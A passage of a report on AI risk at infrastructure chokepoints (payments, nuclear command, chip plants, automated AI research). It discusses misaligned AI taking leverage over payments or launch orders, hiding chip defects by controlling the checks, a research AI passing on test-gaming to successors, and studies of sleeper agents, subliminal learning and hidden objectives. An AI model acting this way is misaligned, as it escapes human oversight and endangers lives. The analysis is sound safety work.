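Past failures suggest that people can improvise ways to pay for a surprisingly long time. A strike closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970. People went on writing cheques that no bank would clear until the strike ended, and pubs and small shops accepted them because the owners knew their customers. This might work less well in a large city where most people pay by phone.

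India was a harsher test because so many of its people were poor and relied on cash. On 8 November 2016 the government cancelled banknotes that made up 86% of the currency by value, and it took months to print enough replacements. The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and his colleagues estimated that this cut growth in economic activity by at least two percentage points that quarter. Newspapers linked around a hundred deaths to the policy, including those of people who collapsed in queues or were turned away by hospitals. Nobody verified the count, and it would miss people who died from eating less, but there was no sign of mass death in a country of 1.3 billion.

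Afghanistan came closest to mass death. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the central bank's reserves, and most foreign aid stopped. Banks limited withdrawals, and many public workers went unpaid. Many markets had food, but people could not afford it. The United Nations estimated that nearly 23 million people, more than half the population, would face acute hunger that winter, and warned that a million children could die. Aid agencies flew in cash and fed millions of people. Nobody declared a famine, but there is no reliable count of the deaths. Drought and the loss of aid also caused much of the hunger, so it is hard to tell how much came from the failure of payments.

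A rough estimate for a richer country leads to a similar conclusion. If a complete payments failure in the UK killed people at the higher estimated rate for the Texas blackout, about 1,400 people would die each day, and it would take about two years to reach a million deaths. The true rate would probably be far lower at first, because homes would still have heat, water and light, and the government could hand out food or order shops to sell on credit. The rate would rise if the failure also stopped deliveries, which is the danger described for logistics.

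### How many people financial crises kill

Most financial crises destroy savings and jobs without stopping payments, and researchers disagree about how many people die as a result. David Stuckler, Christopher Meissner and Lawrence King estimated in 2008 that a banking crisis raises deaths from heart disease by about 6% in rich countries, and by much more in poor ones. Stuckler and two other colleagues later linked the recession that began in 2007 to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America.

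Yet total mortality often falls in a recession. The economist Amy Finkelstein and her colleagues compared parts of the United States that the same recession hit with different severity, and found that death rates fell by about 0.5% for each percentage point rise in unemployment. Cleaner air seems to explain part of the fall.

The toll is larger in poor countries. The economists Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady projected that the global financial crisis would cause 30,000 to 50,000 extra infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. The largest figures come from Russia after the Soviet collapse, where about 2.5 to 3 million more adults died between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at 1991 rates. That is above the threshold for a catastrophe, but the deaths were spread over a decade, a whole political and economic system had broken down, and researchers attribute many of the deaths to alcohol.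 A financial failure caused by an AI would have to go uncorrected for years to kill as many people.

### What an AI would need to cause a catastrophe

People often can't veto a financial transaction in time. Staff at Knight had 45 minutes and made things worse, and the flash crash was over before most people understood it. The five-second pause worked because it was automatic. Trading halts, like the relays on a power grid, are a safeguard only if the system making the trades can't change them.

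Control of a financial system gives more leverage than just the ability to stop all payments. Whoever runs payments can freeze individual accounts and could also pay people to do things, which would help a misaligned AI that needed human workers. But control over payments has a poor record as a way to force a large country to obey. In 2022 Western governments cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main international messaging network for payments, and froze about $300 billion of the central bank's reserves. Russia's economy shrank by only 1% to 2% that year, because it had its own domestic payment system and kept selling oil and gas. An AI would have less power than those governments if officials could disconnect it, and more if every alternative payment system ran on the same AI.

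A stoppage in the financial system alone is therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The most dangerous case would be a nearly cashless country in which one AI system ran the payment network, the records and the backups, and nobody could operate any of them without it. The government could still issue paper money or ration cards, but that might take weeks, during which the country would depend on the food and fuel already in shops and homes.

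Breeden has raised several measures that would make this case less likely, though she was thinking mainly of cyber-attacks. Key firms could keep completely separate backup systems, or prove that they can rebuild their main ones from scratch. Regulators could also arrange for one bank to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine did with its "Power Banking" programme in 2022, when Russian attacks on the grid were causing blackouts.

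## Military command and nuclear weapons

The danger in nuclear command is that crews will correctly carry out a launch order based on a mistake, and nobody can recall a nuclear missile. AI could influence such an order without having the authority to give it. A stoppage in nuclear command, by contrast, kills nobody directly.

### From a warning to a launch

In the American chain of command, which is the best documented, satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within about a minute of launch. Ground radars pick up the missile minutes later, when it rises above their horizon. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) compare the two kinds of evidence and judge whether an attack is under way. If they think it is, they bring the president into a conference call, where a senior officer describes the attack and the responses that planners have prepared. The president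 can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Military staff check a code that proves the order is genuine, then send the order to the crews, who can launch land-based missiles within minutes.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando writes in *Survival* that an intercontinental missile takes less than 30 minutes to reach its target, according to a Russian summary by RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*. Flights between neighbours such as India and Pakistan, or from a submarine near the coast, are shorter. He thinks missiles that fly very fast or evade radar could leave as little as three minutes to react.

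A calculation with invented round numbers shows where the time goes.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Sensors detect the launch and officers report it | 3 |
| Officers judge whether the attack is real | 5 |
| Officers reach the leader and explain the options | 5 |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 5 |
| Total | 18 |

The leader has 12 minutes to decide if the missile's flight lasts 30 minutes, and none if it lasts 15. If AI did the judging and explaining in 2 minutes instead of 10, the leader would have 20 minutes in the first case and 5 in the second. The best argument for using AI in nuclear command is that it could give people more time to think, but this helps only if they use the extra minutes to question the evidence.

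The deadline is also partly a choice, because leaders face it only if they want to launch before the incoming missiles destroy their own. A country with missiles on submarines, which are very hard to find, can wait, confirm that the attack happened, and retaliate later. That option might not last. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US arms-control officials, raises the possibility that AI could make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide.

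AI could enter the chain at five points.

| Stage | What AI could do | How an error could lead to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Interpret signals from satellites and radars | It reports an attack that is not happening |
| Assessment | Combine the warning with intelligence about the other side | It presents a military exercise as preparation for war |
| Recommended options | Draft and rank possible responses | It leaves out waiting, or makes waiting look hopeless |
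| Target selection | Find the other side's launchers and headquarters | It makes a first strike look as if it would succeed |
| Release | Send the launch order | It launches without a human decision |

At the first four points, a person still formally decides.

### Three false alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five Minuteman missiles. According to Orlando, they appeared to be 20 minutes from Soviet territory. Procedure required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors. He decided that the alarm was false because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. Ground radars also showed no missiles. Orlando writes that Petrov did nothing, but Petrov recalled telephoning to report a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for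 missile exhaust.

Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had followed procedure. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, has argued that they would have waited for other evidence. If Podvig is right, Petrov removed one danger, but there were other safeguards against a launch.

On 5 October 1960, a US radar station in Greenland falsely warned NORAD of a Soviet missile attack, with a stated certainty of 99.9%. The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. Orlando writes that the station corrected the error before NORAD told the president, but he does not say how many minutes remained. By a well-known account, a senior NORAD officer had also asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was, and learned that he was in New York, which made an attack on the United States that day hard to believe.

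On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live computer system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, whose own data showed no missiles, and established in about six minutes that no attack was coming. By then, fighter aircraft had already taken off, and a missile launched from the Soviet Union at the start of the alarm would still have been roughly 20 minutes away.

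### How many people a nuclear war would kill

The famine after a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated that more than 2 billion people could die from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia.

Xia and colleagues reason that cities burning in a nuclear war would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. They used models of the climate, major crops and ocean fish to estimate how much food would remain in six scenarios, with between 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot.

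| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| United States and Russia, with allies | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends on the strong assumptions that countries stop trading food and that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. It also assumes that the remaining food keeps as many people as possible alive on about 1,900 calories a day, and that everyone else starves. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* therefore describes 5 billion deaths as a worst case. Countries might keep trading or find new sources of food. But the model leaves out the loss of fuel, fertiliser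 and transport, which would make farming harder even where the climate allowed it.

The amount of soot is the most disputed assumption. In 2018 a team at the American nuclear weapons laboratory in Los Alamos simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to wash it out. Other climate scientists replied that the team had assumed too little burning. Xia and colleagues found that more than 5 million tonnes of soot would cause mass food shortages in almost every country, and that fish, livestock and reduced food waste could not make up the loss. If much less soot rose above the reach of rain, the famine would be far smaller.

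A nuclear war could reach the threshold of a million deaths however this dispute is resolved. In the smaller war, each weapon directly kills about 270,000 people on average, so four would be enough. Even the largest war would probably leave survivors, as RAND's team found.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by having large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, with copies of the same model running all eight in each simulation. Over 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models in three opening situations and ran each combination ten times.

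Four of the models had been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and nuclear strikes made up between 0% and 0.2% of their actions. For the fifth, a version of GPT-4 without that training, the figure was about 7%, and one of its explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models tended to build up their armed forces, and some runs escalated suddenly, in ways the team could not predict. These models are long out of date, so the experiment is useful mainly as history.

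*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. Three models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. Each turn, both players declared what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

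| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of the games each model played. All-out war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, and the game's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one, raised it to the maximum.

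Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all its games with a time limit. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The rules partly explain this. In Payne's game, the player who chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so a model playing to win had a reason to escalate. All the players were AI, so the game does not show how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

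*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. Eight models recommended a course of action in 76 expert-written escalation scenarios, with different countries as the decision-maker. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers.

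That is far below Payne's 95%, but it is the rate for a single answer, and a low rate per answer can become a high rate over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would use one in about a quarter of such games.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, so an official who consulted such a system twice could get different recommendations. The choices depended on which country the model was advising, and three models chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences about a threat to the country's survival.

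These experiments can show that a model's advice is unstable, or that a model seems cautious in one situation but is aggressive in another, but not what it would do with real forces. Newer models may also behave differently. None of the three experiments tested the most likely arrangement, in which a person receives the advice and decides whether to follow it.

### What governments had promised and done by late 2026

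Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. US policy since 2022 has required a human "in the loop" for every decision to begin or end nuclear use, according to Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, which reports on an analysis by Erin Dumbacher. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

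Stronger rules have made less progress. In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. The Russian news site also reported, citing the South China Morning Post, that Russia, China and the United States were seeking an agreement on human control in November 2026. Their leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). The same day, Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping called for keeping it under human control, according to EconoTimes'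 *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

These promises are hard to verify because satellites can count missile silos but can't inspect software. They also concern the final decision, while armed forces are adopting AI for the work that comes before it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), the security researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, notably for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. They say AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" for now, though some work continues, such as protecting nuclear communications from cyber-attack.

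The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* draws on government documents and contracts to argue that AI is entering the systems that predict enemy launches and identify which weapons to disable first. This could be dangerous even if the AI were accurate, because a country that believed its missiles were about to be found and destroyed would have a reason to use them early.

Governments and developers also disagree about what the military may do with the models it buys. When Rivera and colleagues wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had policies against military uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later loosened its terms for national security but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the court's opinion. In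 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused the term, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the exclusion under two laws, with opposite results. In August a California court ruled for the company under one of them and found that the government had retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one, and by mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

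Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to the Department of War's concern that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The case was not about nuclear launch, where a refusal might save lives, but it suggests that a developer's terms only weakly limit military use, since a government can turn to a supplier that accepts its conditions.

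### Is a veto real when only minutes remain?

A person with a veto over a nuclear launch needs both time and a reason to doubt the warning. In all three false alarms, the reason came from outside the faulty part of the system. Petrov knew roughly what a first strike would look like, NORAD's officers in 1960 could ask where Khrushchev was, and their successors in 1979 could check with the stations.

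Separate warning systems protect better against false alarms when their errors are independent. As a hypothetical example, suppose satellites falsely report an attack once in ten years, and independent radars wrongly confirm one in a hundred of those reports. Leaders would then face a false alarm supported by both systems about once in a thousand years. If one AI interpreted both sets of data, and half the time its mistake about the satellites also led it to misread the radars, they would face such an alarm once in 20 years.

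Misalignment could produce the first mistake. A missed attack seems much worse than a false alarm, so developers might penalise a warning system 1,000 times as heavily for a missed attack as for a false alarm. The system would then do best in training by reporting an attack whenever it estimated the chance of one at above about 0.1%. A leader who saw "attack detected" might not know that the estimate could be that low. Developers could avoid this by making the system report the probability, but that figure would have to be accurate for an event that has never occurred.

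Experience with other weapons suggests that people often accept a machine's judgement when time is short. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew. The system had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their own communications equipment had not arrived, so they had little other information.

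People may also check an AI's output carelessly when they have plenty of time. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing intelligence officers, reported that staff spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

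Control over the release of nuclear weapons would also give AI more leverage than any of the functions above. An AI that could send valid launch orders could threaten one city after another, while an AI that ran a power grid could threaten to cut people off only until crews regained control. Launch crews could not tell the AI's orders from the president's.

### Would people keep the decision?

The strongest reason to expect people to stay in charge is that leaders want to. Handing over the launch decision would mean giving up their greatest power, and no nuclear state is known to have done it. Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни* reports that even the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for retaliating if an attack killed the leadership, could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer but did not fire by itself.

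That Bulgarian article also reports an experiment on automated nuclear threats by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz. They described a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia to more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened, and the threat came from either human leaders or an automated system. When the threat was automated, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe that Russia would strike, and members of parliament were about 9% more likely to support backing down. Many participants did not change their minds, and a survey can't show what a government would do in a real crisis. But the result suggests that a leader could gain from handing control to an automated system, or from pretending to have done so.

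The opposing view is that an AI adviser could cause a launch even if people kept the final decision. Rivera and colleagues warned that officials who come to rely on AI advice might carry out its proposals with little thought, which would in effect put the AI in charge. For this to end in nuclear war, the AI's error would have to get past every other check, and the leader would have to believe it and choose to launch instead of waiting. Each condition makes war less likely. A country with submarines and separate warning systems can stop this sequence at several points, and a surprise attack in peacetime would be hard to believe.

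The chain is much easier to complete in a crisis between neighbouring states, when there are only a few minutes of warning and the same AI supplies what every screen shows. A launch could then follow even if AI had reached only the first level of delegation. Nuclear command therefore becomes a chokepoint at a much lower level of delegation than an electricity grid, which becomes one mainly when nobody can run it without AI.

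Armed forces could adopt some simple safeguards, such as keeping at least one warning system whose readings no AI interprets. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to place one-way data links, human operators and mechanical two-key locks between analytical AI and launch systems. These safeguards would do little about AI advice that reaches a leader earlier. If AI had spent months writing intelligence briefings that wrongly portrayed a rival as preparing for war, even an ordinary false alarm from an old radar would look like the attack the leader was expecting.

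## Chip fabrication and AI research

Chip fabrication and AI research are leverage functions, which give whoever runs them influence over other functions or over later AI systems. Nobody would die on the day a chip plant or an AI laboratory stopped work, but either could contribute to a catastrophe through its effects months or years later. Chip plants determine how much computing power exists and who gets it. AI laboratories determine how the next models behave, including models that people may later put in charge of a power grid or a payment network.

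### How few companies can make advanced chips

A chip starts as part of a silicon wafer about 30 centimetres across. Machines lay down thin films, print a pattern on each one with light, and etch away the unwanted parts. The most advanced wafers go through more than a thousand steps over roughly three to five months, and packaging and testing the chips take several more weeks.

Printing the finest patterns on chips requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial machines for this. Each costs around $200 million or more, and ASML ships roughly 50 a year. By most estimates, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

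| What people would have to replace | Rough time |
|---|---|
| A batch of advanced wafers | Three to five months, plus packaging and testing |
| An extreme ultraviolet machine | A year or more |
| One advanced plant | About three and a half years for TSMC's first in Arizona, from the start of building to volume production |
| All of Taiwan's contract chipmaking | At least three years and $350 billion, according to a 2021 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group |

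Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that governments could track new AI chip production fairly easily because so few plants make the chips. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make them without huge plants, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### What AI does in chip design and in the plant

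Since about 2020, Google has used a machine-learning system to arrange the large blocks of circuitry on its AI chips, although other researchers dispute whether it outperforms conventional tools. The software company Synopsys sells a system that tries many combinations of design settings and keeps the best, and by early 2023 its customers had used it on more than 100 commercial designs. Engineers choose among the results and check them with separate verification software, because an error found only after manufacture can delay a chip by months. Chip design is therefore mostly at the second level of delegation, in which AI acts after approval.

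Inside a plant, control software measures some wafers and adjusts the machines for the next batch without anyone approving each adjustment. Machine learning helps by sorting images of defects, estimating measurements that the plant did not take, and predicting when a machine will need maintenance. This automation is close to the fourth level, but only within narrow limits that engineers set. People still repair the machines, including ASML specialists based at customers' plants. Chipmakers publish little about their control systems, so AI may have more authority there than outsiders know.

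### What a chip stoppage would cost

Short stoppages at chip plants have been expensive but not deadly. In August 2018, a computer virus spread through TSMC's plants after staff connected a new machine without scanning it, and recovery took about three days. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within 10 hours. The Texas blackout of February 2021 forced Samsung to shut its plant in Austin, which took more than a month to return to normal.

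The most useful estimate for a long stoppage comes from the same 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, which found that electronics companies would lose about $490 billion in revenue in a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers. That is nearly five times the financial loss that Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe, but only about 0.5% of the world's yearly economic output. The estimate excludes deaths and the effects of the war or disaster that would probably have closed the plants.

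Deaths would come slowly because the chips already in use would keep working. The buffer time in the formula for stoppages is the remaining life of existing equipment. If computers lasted five years and their ages were evenly spread, a fifth would reach the end of their normal life in the first year without new chips. Owners could keep many of those running, and hospitals and power companies could get spares first. Cars, medical devices and grid equipment also rely mainly on older kinds of chip, which many more plants can make.

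Those older chips ran short in 2021. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles, and the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that they would lose $210 billion in sales that year, but the shortage caused no mass deaths. A chip stoppage could kill a million people only if it lasted long enough to disable another function, such as electricity, and people would have years of warning.

### What an AI could do while the plant kept running

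An AI that controlled a plant could do more harm by producing flawed chips than by producing none. In January 2019 TSMC found that a supplier's contaminated chemical had spoiled a large number of wafers, and it expected to lose $550 million in revenue that quarter. If a plant starts 1,000 wafers a day and first tests them electrically after 100 days, an error in the first step could affect 100,000 wafers before the test reveals it. Measurements during production normally catch such errors sooner, but an AI that also ran the measurements could miss or conceal the errors.

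Customers test the chips they buy, so they would notice broken ones. A chip that worked normally until someone activated a hidden function would be harder to catch. Researchers at the University of Michigan built one in 2016 by adding a tiny circuit to a processor. A program could then gain full control of the machine by running a particular sequence of instructions. The researchers argued that ordinary tests would be very unlikely to find the circuit. But to cause a catastrophe this way, an AI would have to alter designs without the designers noticing, get the chips into vital equipment, and wait years for that equipment to enter service.

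Deciding which customers get chips is a more direct source of power. Suppose two AI developers have equal computing power and each normally doubles it every year. If a chipmaker's AI refused to supply one of them, that developer would have a quarter of its rival's computing power after two years. But the customer would notice at once, and managers, courts and governments would have most of those two years to reverse the refusal.

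The answers to the three questions are fairly reassuring for chip fabrication. A stoppage does not kill anyone directly, almost nothing a plant does becomes irreversible within minutes, and control over chip supply takes months or years to have an effect. Chip fabrication is therefore extremely concentrated but not a chokepoint at the current level of delegation to AI. That could change if AI ran the design, the plant and the checks together, because people might not discover a hidden flaw until the chips were in use everywhere.

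### Two ways automated AI research could go wrong

AI research differs from chipmaking because it can change what other AI systems try to do. Most warnings about automating AI research concern recursive self-improvement, which I. J. Good described in 1965 and which might lead quickly to superintelligence. The harm would then come from a system's ability, so that danger is outside the scope of this report.

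A separate danger is that AI systems could pass on their flaws, even to successors that are little or no more capable. A misaligned research system could help build a successor about as capable as itself, the successor could inherit the misalignment, and people could then give it authority over something that many lives depend on. Barnett makes the related argument that weaker systems should also be restrained if they can help build dangerous ones. He adds that the danger of automating AI research may be less obvious than that of a model with immediately harmful abilities.

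Suppose a laboratory's research AI has learned to favour work that passes tests over sound work, and the laboratory is building a new model for power grid control rooms.

1. **The laboratory gives the flawed system research work.** Staff could notice the flaw in earlier trials, but a system that is good at passing tests may do well in those too.
2. **The system helps to train the successor.** It writes practice problems, grades answers and edits code. A person who read a sample of the grades could see that it gave full marks to unsafe plans.
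3. **The successor learns the flaw.** It earns high marks for keeping alarms quiet, whether or not the grid is safe. Staff could compare it with a model trained on grades from experienced grid operators.
4. **The laboratory tests the successor.** Testers could notice if they used problems that the research AI had neither written nor seen.
5. **A grid company gives the successor authority.** Its engineers could run the new model alongside their existing software for months and investigate every difference.
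6. **The successor meets a situation in which quiet alarms and a safe grid are different things.** Only operators with independent readings, and relays that the AI does not control, can now prevent a blackout.

People would have five opportunities to stop the sequence before anyone was in danger. The number of opportunities matters less if the research AI has influenced the checks. For example, if it wrote the laboratory's tests, they might reflect its mistaken idea of a good plan.

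### Evidence that flaws can pass between models

Experiments support some of these steps. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on the numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the model that produced the numbers had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but a model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions.

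This hidden channel generally worked only when both models had started as copies of the same model, so a laboratory that trained a new model from scratch would close it. A research AI could still pass on its flaws in the more ordinary way, by grading its successor against its own faulty standard.

Other experiments tested whether developers could find or remove a flaw. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave a model a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only converse with it failed. Researchers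 planted the flaws in both experiments, so neither shows how often such flaws arise by accident. The second result is encouraging for laboratories but less so for their customers, who can usually only converse with a model.

A flaw could also become more or less common over several generations. If each model misbehaves *k* times as often as the one before it, then:

**Rate after *n* generations = starting rate × *kⁿ***

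Suppose the first model misbehaves in 1 task out of 10,000, and each successor misbehaves *k* times as often as the model before it. If *k* is 2, the tenth successor misbehaves in about 1 task out of 10. If *k* is 0.8, because developers remove some of the problem in each generation, the rate falls to about 1 in 93,000. Nobody has measured *k* for real generations of models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound" until people lose control of them. A problem that doubled with each model would soon be hard to miss, but a flaw that appeared only in unusual conditions, such as a grid emergency, would be much more likely to escape notice.

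### How much research laboratories have delegated

Little is publicly known about how much AI research is delegated to AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The best-known measures also define delegation differently.

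| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of lines added to the company's production code that it can attribute to its AI model, Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research and development in which Claude does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises | 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI's "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this |
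| Kirgis and colleagues' case studies | Whether the original researchers accept the results when AI agents work on their unpublished research questions | They rejected both results |

The figure for merged code sounds the most dramatic but is the weakest evidence of how much authority Claude has, because an engineer may choose the task, describe it and review the result while Claude writes every line. Anthropic also warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so its engineers' eightfold increase in daily output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

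The index is closer to a measure of delegation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads". Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026, and Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5 in August. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. The scale doesn't record whether staff could still do the work without AI.

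OpenAI made its claim in *Research acceleration* (2026) and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had intervened in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents that need that much help can still be useful, but they have not taken over the work.

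Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work closer to independent research by giving them research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected their work. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, though the result fits other evidence that AI is better at running experiments than at judging which are worth running.

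Anthropic's test of research judgement supports the same conclusion. The company asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

In April 2026, Claude agents also designed every experiment in a project on the AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the measured gap between poor and ideal supervision, while two human researchers closed 23%. However, people chose the problem and the scoring system, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

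### Whether delegation is speeding up progress

Faster progress would leave people less time to notice an inherited flaw. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its rate of progress had risen by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that report with access to private data. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its warning threshold.

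On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. One way to meet it is to make, or expect to make, two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely. According to Zinner, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Outsiders can't easily check that forecast, and Anthropic has admitted that it once recognised an acceleration only afterwards.

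After an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods, and was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the scores may exaggerate real progress because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

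Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

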